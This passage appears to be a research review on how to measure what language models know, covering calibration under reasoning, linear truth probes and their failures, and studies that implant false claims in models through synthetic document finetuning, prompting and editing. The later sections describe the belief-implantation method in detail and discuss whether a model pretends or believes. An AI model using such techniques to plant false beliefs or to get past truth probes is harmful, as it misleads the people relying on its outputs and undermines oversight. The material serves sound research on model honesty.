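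### After the model has written out its reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this changes what the probability of the answer measures. Let *r* be the reasoning that a model writes after question *q*. The probability that it ends up answering "Yes" is an average over everything it might have written:

$$P(\text{Yes}\mid q)=\sum_r P(r\mid q)\,P(\text{Yes}\mid q,r)$$

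Suppose a model reasons before it answers, concluding "Yes" in 70% of attempts and "No" in 30%, and then gives a probability of 0.99 to whichever answer it reached. A researcher who reads the final token's probabilities after one attempt will see 0.99 for either "Yes" or "No". The average probability of "Yes" across attempts is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70, but the researcher can't learn this from a single attempt.

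*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a plan to compare token probabilities with the confidence that models state in words, and to check both against correct answers. The researchers concluded that the comparison conflicted with step-by-step reasoning. If the reasoning contains a phrase like "therefore the answer should be: C", the probability of "C" at the end is heavily biased, because it mostly measures whether the model will repeat what it has just written.

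Reasoning can also justify more confidence, since a model that has worked through a correct proof should be surer of the result. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes a model's estimate before reasoning that it will solve the problem from its estimate afterward that its answer is correct. The two can differ without being inconsistent, and training models to state both improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. But a final-token probability of 0.99 isn't a good estimate of whether the answer is correct, because "C" is just as easy to predict after a flawed argument that ends in "C" as after a sound one.

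*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested how reasoning affects calibration in models that process images and text. It measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it was right. Reasoning usually increased this error when confidence was based on answer probability. For one model on a test of visual mathematics, the error rose from 0.047 to 0.200. When confidence was based on agreement among repeated answers, reasoning improved calibration in all 16 combinations of model and test that could be compared. Of three confidence measures, answer probability was the best calibrated in 13 of 16 cases without reasoning, and agreement was the best calibrated in 13 of 16 with reasoning.

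Counting repeated answers is the obvious remedy, because it estimates the average in the equation above, but it can understate how likely the most common answer is to be true. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models became underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned step by step. If 60% of the attempts at each problem reach the right answer and the others make various mistakes, the most common answer will be right almost every time, but its share will be only 0.60. This is because the share measures how reliable a single attempt is.

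Their explanation for good calibration in base models predicts this failure. Training can correct a model's overconfidence only if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to give each answer. This is easy when the question asks for the capital of France, but hard when it requires a long calculation. To test this, they trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's answers from the question alone. The models were better calibrated where the add-ons' predictions were more accurate. The number of parameters made no clear difference.

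Reasoning improved the calibration of repeated answers in one study and damaged it in the other, probably largely because the models started from different levels of calibration. The base models were already well calibrated without reasoning, so there was little room for improvement. One of the image models, a post-trained version of Gemma 3 with four billion parameters, had a calibration error of 0.521 on visual mathematics without reasoning and still had an error of 0.268 with it.

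Research on other confidence measures also gives little reason to expect more reasoning to fix calibration. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that reasoning models were generally overconfident, and became more so with deeper reasoning, especially when it didn't make them more accurate. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in small models on problems designed to mislead, with weaker evidence for larger models.

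### Why calibration does not prove belief

If 60% of the claims in a test are true, a program that gives every claim a probability of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, even if it hasn't read any of them. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by inventing small worlds in which the researchers can calculate the correct probability for every case. In one, a model reads a description of a company and estimates the chance that the company will default on its debts, which for one company is 0.123. The researchers can then score each estimate separately, whereas calibration only compares averages over groups of cases.

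Suppose half the companies have a true default probability of 0.1 and the other half 0.9. A model that always answers 0.5 is calibrated, but every answer is off by 0.4. We can't measure this error on ordinary factual questions, because a claim like "Fincher directed Fight Club" is either true or false, and nobody can look up what credence a model should have given its training.

Base-rate guessing doesn't explain the best results, since P(True) also separated right answers from wrong ones. But a model could do this by imitation. Keeling and Street quote Stephanie Lin and colleagues, who point out that a model could be calibrated "by simply imitating a calibrated individual". For example, a model trained on an excellent forecaster's records could learn which questions she answers with confidence and which with doubt. If its probabilities for "Yes" match hers, they will be about as well calibrated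 as hers, even if the model has learned only how she answers.

To imitate her answers to new questions, the model needs much of the information she would use. But the resulting probability could be either the model's own estimate of the truth or its estimate of what she would say. These estimates would differ when she is wrong and the model has enough information to identify the right answer. For instance, the popular answers on a test of common misconceptions are false. Nakkiran and colleagues say that their theory allows for poor calibration on such questions, but the 52-billion-parameter model from 2022 was well calibrated on a test of this kind when the prompt listed the answer options. This is better evidence that the model is sensitive to truth than calibration on ordinary trivia would be. However, text that debunks misconceptions is also common, and a good imitator would have learned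 from it.

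## Do models encode knowledge that their output probabilities miss?

Log-probabilities and P(True) both come from the last step of a model's computation. Before that step, the model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. The activations might contain information about which answer is right even when the output probabilities favor a wrong one. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as truth, from the activations.

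Probes often identify correct answers better than the model's own output probabilities do. This is good evidence that the probabilities can understate what a model has learned, but weaker evidence that a probe measures what the model believes.

### How a probe works

To build a truth probe, researchers collect statements they can confidently label true or false. They run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually for the last token. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole statement. In Llama-3.1-8B, these activations are a list of 4,096 numbers, which we can call *h*.

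Most probes are linear. They multiply each number by a weight, add up the results together with a constant *b*, and convert the total into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant so that *p* is close to 1 for statements labeled "true" and close to 0 for the rest. Training doesn't change the language model. The researchers then test the probe on new statements.

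The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. Marks and Tegmark also use a simpler method, the mass-mean probe, which finds a direction by subtracting the model's average activations on false statements from its average activations on true ones.

If a linear probe can separate true from false statements about cities that weren't in its training data, the relevant information must come from the model's activations, because the probe contains no facts about geography and is too simple to compute them. But a probe learns whatever best predicts its labels, and in a small set of statements, several other properties may predict the labels as well as truth does.

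### Ranking a thousand answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared a probe with output probabilities on the same questions. They treat knowledge of a fact as a matter of degree. For each question, they pair every right answer with every wrong one and count the pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$$

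By this definition, a model fully knows the answer if K is 1. The definition works with any score, so researchers can compare answer probability, P(True) and a probe on one scale. A model has hidden knowledge if a score that uses its activations gives a clearly higher average K than any score that uses only its output probabilities.

One of their questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" Volvo Buses makes a bus called the B58, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table gives the scores of six answers for Gemma 2 9B.

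| Answer | Right? | Answer probability | Length-normalized | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
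| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. Answer probability ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" above none. Normalizing for length also puts "BMW Group" above "Volvo". P(True) does better, but it gives "Volvo Buses" the same score as "BMW Group", and a tie doesn't count. Only the probe ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones.

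Even so, the probe gives "Volvo Buses" only 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080. If these numbers were credences, the model would consider each of the six answers more likely wrong than right. K depends only on the order of the answers, so a perfect K does not imply confidence. Ranking "Volvo" at 0.080 above "BMW Group" at 0.065 counts as much as it would if the scores were 0.99 and 0.01.

The study used about 1,700 questions about who a person married, which company made a product, which label signed a musician and who wrote a book. Gekhman and colleagues chose these subjects because the answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each of three post-trained models, versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For 64% of questions, the samples didn't include the reference answer, so the researchers added it. Another language model graded the answers,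 and the researchers estimated its accuracy at over 99% after checking 1,080 of its grades by hand.

They also designed the probe's training data to prevent two shortcuts. If the wrong answers were ones the model would never give, the probe could succeed by detecting improbable text. If the right answers came mostly from easy questions and the wrong ones from hard questions, the probe could learn to recognize easy questions. The researchers therefore used only questions that the model normally answered correctly, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one that the same model had produced at high temperature.

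For all three models and all four subjects, the probe had a higher average K than any of the output scores. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best output score, in relative terms. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, mainly because Llama's K for P(True) was high. P(True) had a higher K than both versions of answer probability in every case. Some of the knowledge that answer probability misses therefore appears in a model's output when researchers ask it whether a proposed answer is correct.

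For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet for 9% of the questions, the probe scored the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once. Sampling more answers would help little in such cases, because the probe can pick the correct answer only if it is among the samples.

This limits the practical benefit. The models' usual answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probability raised this to 22.3%, and choosing with the probe raised it to 23.7%. When the researchers made sure that the sampled answers included the correct one, the probe reached 32.0%. Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained the least from the probe, going from 22.7% to 23.7%. This is possible because one score can rank a long list of answers much better than another and still usually put the same answer first.

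The 40% figure also depends on which scores the study used. By definition, hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible score based on output probabilities, but Gekhman and colleagues compared it with only three. They measured P(True) without solved examples in the prompt, although such examples had greatly improved its calibration in Anthropic's 2022 tests. They trained the probe on answers to 2,000 labeled questions. P(True) might close part of the gap with a better prompt or some training.

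### Disagreement without concealment

When a probe favors the right answer and the output favors a wrong one, the model may encode the right answer but output another. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) argue in *Cognitive Dissonance* that most such disagreements have other explanations. Often, the output is confidently wrong while the probe is unsure, which they call confabulation. In other cases, which they call heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the output on others. They reserve the word "deception" for cases where the output is confidently wrong and the probe confidently right, and they keep the quotation marks because they don't claim that the models intend to deceive.

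They tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J, base models from 2019 and 2021, on three sets of questions. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy.

| | Yes-no questions | Science questions with two options | True or false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Weighted average of the two | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

Confident contradictions were rare on the first two sets. The probe did better mainly because it was better calibrated, which helped when the model was uncertain. On the science questions, combining the probe with the output improved accuracy by nearly two more points, so the output must have contained useful information that the probe missed.

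The exception was the true or false claims, where the probe and the output often confidently contradicted each other, but the probe was also often wrong. The output was no more accurate than chance, so the prompt may not have worked, and Liu and colleagues think a better one probably exists.

They also checked how much a probe gains from labeled examples. After they trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, its output beat the original model's probe by 6.9% on the science questions and 4.0% on the claims, but lost by 1.7% on the yes-no questions. Comparing a trained probe with an untrained output therefore overstates how much knowledge the output is missing.

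This criticism applies only partly to *Inside-Out*. A signal that the model is unsure about a question can't raise K, because it is the same for every answer. But K counts a narrow lead as much as a wide one, so some of the probe's advantage may come from slight leanings toward the right answer. The scores for the Volvo question look more like such a leaning than like a fact that the model has learned but doesn't output.

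### Separating truth from probable text

True statements are often probable, so a truth probe might only be detecting the model's estimate of how probable the text is. Marks and Tegmark tested this by training a probe on probability instead of truth. They collected 10,000 pieces of text that made no factual claims and ended each with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, according to LLaMA-13B. The probe distinguished true translations of Spanish words from false ones, because the true ones are more probable. It did worse than chance on other sets, especially those where "not" makes the false statements more probable.

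Truth probes did much better on unfamiliar material. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, a probe trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their "smaller than" counterparts was over 95% accurate on the statements about Spanish translations. The two sets differ in both topic and sentence structure.

The wording of the statements could still give the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured this by training classifiers on the letters and words of each statement alone, without a language model. Their accuracy is a floor, and a probe shows something about the model only by exceeding it. The share of the possible improvement that a probe achieves is

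$$\frac{\text{probe}-\text{floor}}{1-\text{floor}}$$

The floor was near chance for most of Marks and Tegmark's sets, but 0.97 to 0.99 for the number comparisons. Almost every statement in those sets that begins "Ninety-eight is larger than" is true, so a probe's success on them shows very little.

When Garg trained the text classifier on the number comparisons and tested it on the Spanish translations, its accuracy fell to 0.49. The published probes had reached 0.97, closing 94% of the gap between the text classifier and perfect accuracy. On negated translations, after training on statements about cities with and without "not", the text classifier scored 0.50 and the probes scored 0.96 to 0.99. Probes had a much smaller advantage in a study that used them to read a user's age, gender, education and economic status from a model's activations. They scored 0.94 to 0.98, while a text classifier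 scored 0.92 to 0.98 using only the words of the conversations.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses the direction a probe finds. They showed it two translations marked "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by a new statement and the words "This statement is:". While the model processed a false statement, they added the probe's direction to its activations and measured how the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE" changed. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labels the false statement "TRUE" as confidently as it labels a true one. A mass-mean direction from statements about cities, with and without "not", scored 0.85 in LLaMA-2-13B. Subtracting the direction from the activations for true statements, to make them seem false, scored 0.97.

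This shows that the direction affects the model's answers, but the control direction also had a large effect. The mass-mean direction from text that was merely likely or unlikely scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same test. Marks and Tegmark could not explain why a direction that classifies truth so badly has this effect. The transfer results therefore give better evidence than the interventions do that the models represent truth separately from probability.

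### Grammar as a test case

Grammar can be separated more cleanly from log-probability, because researchers can test a grammar probe on plausibility, which it should ignore. If two sentences are both grammatical, the probe should be poor at choosing the more plausible one, whereas log-probability should be good at it.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, took 50,000 sentences from news and books and damaged copies of them by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained probes on six base models of one to nine billion parameters to tell the originals from the damaged copies. On three English tests of grammar, the probes separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the average log-probability per token did, but log-probability was better at telling which of two grammatical sentences was more plausible.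 If the probes measured only probability, they should not have shown this reversal.

Probes trained on English also beat log-probability on most tests in six other languages. Dutch minimal pairs were an exception, with Llama-3.1-8B's log-probabilities 84% accurate at identifying the grammatical sentence and its probe 77% accurate.

The grammar probes' scores correlated only weakly to moderately with log-probability (0.09 to 0.47). A separate probe on the last token's activations explained 51% to 68% of the variation in sentences' average log-probability. Adding log-probability to the grammar probe did not consistently improve it. The activations apparently contain enough information to estimate grammar and probability separately, while log-probability combines grammar with everything else that makes a sentence likely.

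Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with 25 models and mass-mean probes. They also tested their probes on sentences that differed in plausibility or truth, and found that properties other than grammaticality could not fully explain the separation between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The probes also worked on many kinds of grammatical error and, to some degree, in other languages.

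These results support the general claim that a model can encode a distinction that its log-probabilities show poorly, but they don't establish that models represent truth. The method is harder to apply to truth. Wang and colleagues could generate training examples automatically because shuffling a sentence's words nearly always makes it ungrammatical, but no such procedure reliably turns a true sentence into a false one, whatever the subject.

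### Why predicting text could produce a truth signal

Training rewards a model for predicting text, whether or not the text is true, so it isn't obvious why the model would represent truth. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, recognizing a falsehood helps a model predict what comes next. For example, someone who has written that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the earth is flat.

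They studied this in an artificial language. Each text consists of a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, as in "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and the language has 100 attributes. The best prediction for the last word then depends on whether the model takes the first pair into account:

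| What the model uses | Probability it should give the correct last attribute |
|---|---|
| Ignores the first pair | 0.802 |
| Sees that the first attribute is correct | 0.998 |
| Sees that the first attribute is wrong | 0.010 |

With a large number of attributes, the average improvement in prediction, measured in bits, is

$$H(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

This is 0.72 bits when ρ is 0.8, and it peaks at 1 bit when half the texts are true. Even when 99% are true, the model can gain 0.08 bits by keeping track of truth.

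A one-layer model learned in two phases. When 99% of the texts were true, it memorized the correct attributes within about 1,000 training steps, but a probe could separate true texts from false ones only after about 7,500. At about the same time, the model started giving the correct last attribute a lower probability in false texts.

When the input is "France, Paris", the attribute the model has memorized for France largely cancels the one in the input, which leaves smaller activations than "France, Rome" does. The next operation rescales the activations to a standard size, which makes the following prediction more confident after a match than after a mismatch and lets a linear probe tell the two apart. In the simplified model that Ravfogel and colleagues analyzed mathematically, a linear probe can't do this without the rescaling.

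They found related behavior in Llama-3-8B. The correct answer was about 4.5 times as probable after two true sentences as after two false ones. When they shifted the model's activations in the direction of true statements, the correct answer tended to become more probable, even after false sentences.

This suggests how a model's output could differ from what its activations encode. After a series of false sentences, a good predictor should assign a higher probability to further false ones. A model can therefore give a false sentence a high probability partly because its activations encode that the previous sentences were false.

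The theory is less well supported for natural text. Ravfogel and colleagues analyzed news articles in which annotators had labeled about 2% of events as certainly not factual. Two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance would predict. But an article can truthfully report that a merger did not happen, so the label doesn't necessarily mark a false claim. Ravfogel and colleagues present their model as only one way a truth signal might arise.

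The model also uses a limited notion of truth, in which the "correct" attribute is the one that most often follows the subject in training. If most texts repeated a myth, the same mechanism would treat the myth as true.

### Where truth probes fail

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reproduced an earlier type of truth probe, a small neural network, on LLaMA-30B. The probe did well on ordinary statements about new topics. They then negated some of the statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows the range of accuracy over three layers.

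| | Ordinary statements | Negated, after training on ordinary statements | Negated, after training that included other negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

Most results in the middle column are below chance, so the probes were often detecting something that adding "not" doesn't change, such as whether the words in a statement belong together. In the last column, accuracy was poor even though the training data included the original, positive version of every negated statement.

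Marks and Tegmark got much better results by training on simple statements with and without "not". The choice of layer can also matter. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements like "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 to layer 10, the probes classified nearly all such statements correctly and nearly all the negated ones incorrectly. By the middle layers, they classified both correctly. Layer choice can't explain the earlier failures, though, because Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers. Their model, statements and type of probe were also different, so the cause remains unclear.

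Besides struggling with negation, probes can also fail on claims longer than those they were trained on. Poulis and colleagues measured how often a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is chance. They used claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on the same kind of claim about only two cities scored 0.57 on these lists, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about whether the claim was true, but in a different form from the one the first probe was trained to detect. Similarly, a probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

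The direction that separates true from false statements also depends on the prompt. It became almost unrelated to the original one when Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements. The evidence fits better with several signals that overlap on simple facts than with a single internal mark for truth, which should give one direction that works in all these cases. The models in this study had only two to nine billion parameters. Larger ones may have a more unified signal, since Marks and Tegmark's probes transferred better in larger models.

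Even a probe that passed every such test would have learned from labels that people supplied. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that researchers can label only statements whose truth they can establish. On those statements, the labels can't distinguish "true" from "true and easy to verify online" or "commonly believed". Marks and Tegmark acknowledge this limit, since all their statements are uncontroversial. If the labelers share a mistaken belief, a probe for common belief would score higher than a probe for truth. For example, one of the data sets labels "Humans have five senses" as true, although scientists count more. One way to distinguish these properties is to use models trained to assert falsehoods.

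Researchers can also train a probe without labels. One method gives the probe pairs of opposite statements and requires its two outputs to add up to about 1. To stop the probe from outputting 0.5 every time, the method also penalizes the square of the smaller output. The penalty is 0.16 for outputs of 0.6 and 0.4, but only 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01. Training therefore pushes the probe toward extreme outputs, however uncertain the model is. In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, the probe also learned to satisfy both requirements simply by detecting which statement contained "not".

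Ordinary probes have a related problem, because they can turn a model's activations into accurate probabilities that don't match any estimate the model itself uses. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts stock prices with the help of an uncle who is always wrong. If the uncle expects a price to rise, the forecaster predicts a fall. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are the opposite of what he believes.

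### What the gap implies for log-probabilities

The uncle example weakens the case for treating a probe's output as a belief, but it doesn't show that log-probability is a good measure of knowledge. The forecaster couldn't have predicted the prices unless the uncle's advice contained information about them. Similarly, if a probe ranks the answers to unfamiliar questions better than log-probability does, and the wording alone can't explain the difference, the activations must contain information that the log-probabilities don't reflect. This holds even if the probe is an imperfect measure of truth.

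*Inside-Out* meets most of these conditions. It tested the probe on questions not used to train it, and the wrong answers came from the models themselves. A classifier that uses only the wording would be a useful further check, because "Volvo Buses", unlike "BMW", shares a word with the question. Garg's tests did not cover this study.

If the result holds, a low answer probability doesn't show that a model lacks a fact. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo Buses" almost none, yet a linear probe on its activations ranked "Volvo Buses" first. A researcher who looked only at answer probability would have concluded that the model had confused the bus with the engine. P(True) would have made the model look undecided between Volvo Buses and BMW Group.

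It is unclear how often this happens in other models. Gekhman and colleagues used models with seven to nine billion parameters because the method takes a lot of compute, and even among these, the gap was four times as large in Gemma as in Llama. The 40% average is therefore a poor basis for correcting another model's scores. Researchers who need to know whether a particular model has learned a fact should at least compare its answer probability with P(True). This needs no access to activations, and in every model tested, P(True) detected some of the knowledge that answer probability missed.

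## What do the measures show when a model is trained to assert a falsehood?

When two measures disagree about an ordinary fact, researchers can't look up what the model has learned. They can partly solve this problem by training a model to assert something false, such as that Britain never left the European Union. They then know which claim the training promoted and can compare each measure before and after. They still don't know whether the model believes the claim or has only learned to repeat it, but these two outcomes should differ on at least some measures.

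### The usual success score

The standard score comes from knowledge editing, which tries to change single facts in a finished model. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced an editing method called ROME and a test set called CounterFact. Each item replaces a true answer with a false one, such as Rome instead of Paris as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The edit succeeds if

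$$P(\text{new answer}\mid\text{prompt})>P(\text{old answer}\mid\text{prompt})$$

This is a log-probability comparison between two answers, so it ignores all the others. With invented numbers for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of":

| | Rome | Paris | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 0.002 | 0.70 | 0.298 |
| After edit A | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| After edit B | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

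Both edits count as successes, although the second mainly damaged the model's ability to answer. Meng and colleagues therefore also recorded the size of the difference and repeated the comparison with reworded prompts and with related subjects whose answers should not change.

These additions catch crude failures, but they can't show whether the model has accepted the new fact, for example whether it would now suggest a flight to Italy when asked to plan a trip to the Eiffel Tower. ROME changes the model until the new answer becomes probable after the prompt, so a high score mainly confirms that the method worked as designed.

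### Three ways to implant a claim

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) set a higher standard by asking whether a model uses an implanted claim in other tasks, defends it under pressure, and represents it internally as it represents true statements. They implanted 24 claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a post-trained model. Nine were egregiously false, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Five were subtler technical falsehoods, five were about events before the model's training data ended, and five were about later events.

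For each claim, they wrote a description of a world in which it is true, with background and consequences, and then tried three methods. The simplest was a persuasive system prompt, the instructions a model reads before a conversation. They had another model write 20 such prompts and kept the most effective. The second method was AlphaEdit, a more recent relative of ROME, which they applied to the description one sentence at a time.

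The third was synthetic document finetuning. A language model writes articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the claim as true, and the researchers train the target model to predict the text of these documents. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Each synthetic document began with a special marker that the model was not trained to predict. Without the marker and the web pages, the model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

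### Using and defending a false claim

One false claim was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether a model used this claim, the researchers asked it for code for a smart oven, safety advice for bakery kitchens, or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth. Both prompting and synthetic documents usually produced responses that fitted the false claim, though less often for egregious claims. AlphaEdit mostly failed, but it was designed for short facts, and these claims came with whole stories.

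The two successful methods gave different results under pressure. In one test, the system prompt told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer according to what it actually believed. One implanted claim was that Kansas voters had approved a 2022 amendment removing abortion protections, which they in fact rejected. In the published example, the model trained on documents still answered that the amendment had passed, while the model given the claim only in its system prompt answered that voters had defeated it.

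Models trained on synthetic documents also mostly kept asserting the false claims during a four-turn debate with another model, except for some of the egregious ones. More reasoning made little difference. When Slocum and colleagues repeated the training with Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and let it reason for up to 1,200 tokens, it changed its position partway through in 10% of cases or fewer. They suggest that current models may not have learned to use reasoning to question their own beliefs.

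A model might also be pretending. When the researchers told the original model to pretend that a claim was true, it gave the false answer to most open and multiple-choice questions, so these questions alone can't distinguish pretense from belief. It kept up the pretense much less often when told to scrutinize its answers. It also gave the false answer less often when this would cause real harm. In those cases, the model trained on documents gave the false answer more often than the pretending model did for the subtle claims and the events before the cutoff. This is better evidence of belief than any number of direct questions, because the model has learned to avoid causing harm and a false answer conflicts with that.

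The model's log-probabilities before training helped predict how well training would instill a false claim. Slocum and colleagues measured the original model's log-probability for the false option in two-option questions. On most of their measures of success, this log-probability explained about 60% of the variation across the 24 claims. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 were a weaker predictor. The log-probabilities therefore gave some indication of how hard a claim was to instill, but only a rough one for any single claim.

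### The inverse cube law

A model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems. Under this law, doubling the distance between two objects reduces the force between them to an eighth, instead of the correct quarter. The claim also affected the model's estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. But when Slocum and colleagues showed the model a text that stated the inverse cube law and asked for a critique, it could identify the law as false.

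The gravity model had probably learned the new law without losing the old one, and the task determined which law it used. The request for a critique may also have prompted it to look for the likeliest mistake, since such a request implies that the text contains one. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained on the Kansas claim received the same kind of request and failed to find the error. A log-probability comparison would favor whichever law the prompt led the gravity model to use. Averaging over prompts would give a number in between, but this wouldn't show that the model was unsure about gravity, because it might be confident of one law when solving problems and of the other when checking a text.

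### Probes on implanted claims

Slocum and colleagues also trained a truth probe on general knowledge and applied it to the implanted claims. They counted a success only if the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. By this standard, synthetic documents and prompting both succeeded for most claims outside the egregious category.

The prompting result is a problem for the probe, which classified claims given in a system prompt as true even though models often dropped them under pressure. The probe may have detected what the model was treating as true in that conversation, which can differ from what the model would still assert when challenged.

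In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any linear difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, then trained probes on these claims and 20 facts they had not implanted, leaving out one topic at a time for testing. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but failed on all those about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and on three of the five about events before it.

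If a probe finds no difference between these claims and ordinary facts, that is fairly good evidence that the model represents them the same way. A difference is weaker evidence that the model disbelieves the claims. The synthetic documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, and one of the probes relied partly on features related to how normal or unusual something is. That probe may have detected the style of the training documents rather than a judgment that the claims were false.

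### Three readings that disagree

The measures can also give completely different results. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. To produce the answers, they told a model to answer incorrectly, then had it rewrite each answer three times to make it more wrong. Another model rated every answer from 1 to 10 for wrongness, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, one answer was Madrid (level one), another was London (level three), and another was "floating in the Gulf of Mexico" (level five).

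Before training, the researchers removed the instruction to answer incorrectly, so the model saw only ordinary questions with confident wrong answers. They trained separate models on each level, and control models on correct answers. They then took three measurements on new questions from the same subjects.

The first measure was the model's open answer. The second came from a multiple-choice question that listed the true answer and one wrong answer from each level. They rotated the options through all six positions and averaged the probability of each option's letter, so that the model's preference for a letter such as "A" would not decide the result. The third measure was how well a truth probe separated true answers from wrong ones.

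| Reading | Before training | After training on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Open answer | No trained tendency to answer wrongly | Wrong, to about the degree of the training answers |
| Multiple-choice probabilities | Favor the true answer, and rank the others by how wrong they are | Still favor the true answer |
| Truth probe | Separates true answers from wrong ones, more clearly the more wrong they are | Separates them less well, with a larger shift after training on more wrong answers |

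A researcher who relied on a single measure would conclude that the model now believes the wrong answers, still believes the true ones, or has partly changed its beliefs, depending on the measure. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this disagreement between measures internal inconsistency, and found that it grew as the training answers became more wrong.

### Which reading is the belief?

Of the measures, the open answers are the weakest evidence of belief, because the training acted directly on them. The test questions were also new, so the model had not been trained on wrong answers to them. If its answers reflected its beliefs, it would have had to form a new false belief about each question. A simpler explanation is that it learned a habit of answering wrongly.

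The multiple-choice probabilities show that this habit did not erase the information needed to recognize the right answer, because the model still favored the true option on questions it had not seen in training. But these probabilities aren't necessarily the model's real belief. The training used open questions, so the new habit may not have carried over to lettered ones. If the researchers had instead trained the model to choose wrong letters, and its open answers had stayed correct, the same reasoning would lead us to call the open answers its real belief.

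In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, training on synthetic documents changed answers to multiple-choice questions about as much as answers to open questions. Documents can describe a claim's causes and consequences, whereas a model can learn to give a short wrong answer by changing little except how it replies. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test synthetic documents, so this comparison is between studies that used different models and claims.

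The question format affects the probe less, but there are two possible explanations for why the probe separates true and false answers less well after training. The model may have come to represent the wrong answers as closer to true, or the training may have changed the model's activations in a way that made the probe less accurate. The weaker separation therefore doesn't establish that the model believes the false answers.

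This experiment best supports the conclusion that the model retained information about the right answers but did not use it when it answered freely. It does not justify calling any of the three readings a belief. The case for belief is stronger for some of the claims implanted through synthetic documents, where the model's answers, its choices in other tasks and its internal representations all changed in the same direction.

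### The link to misaligned behavior

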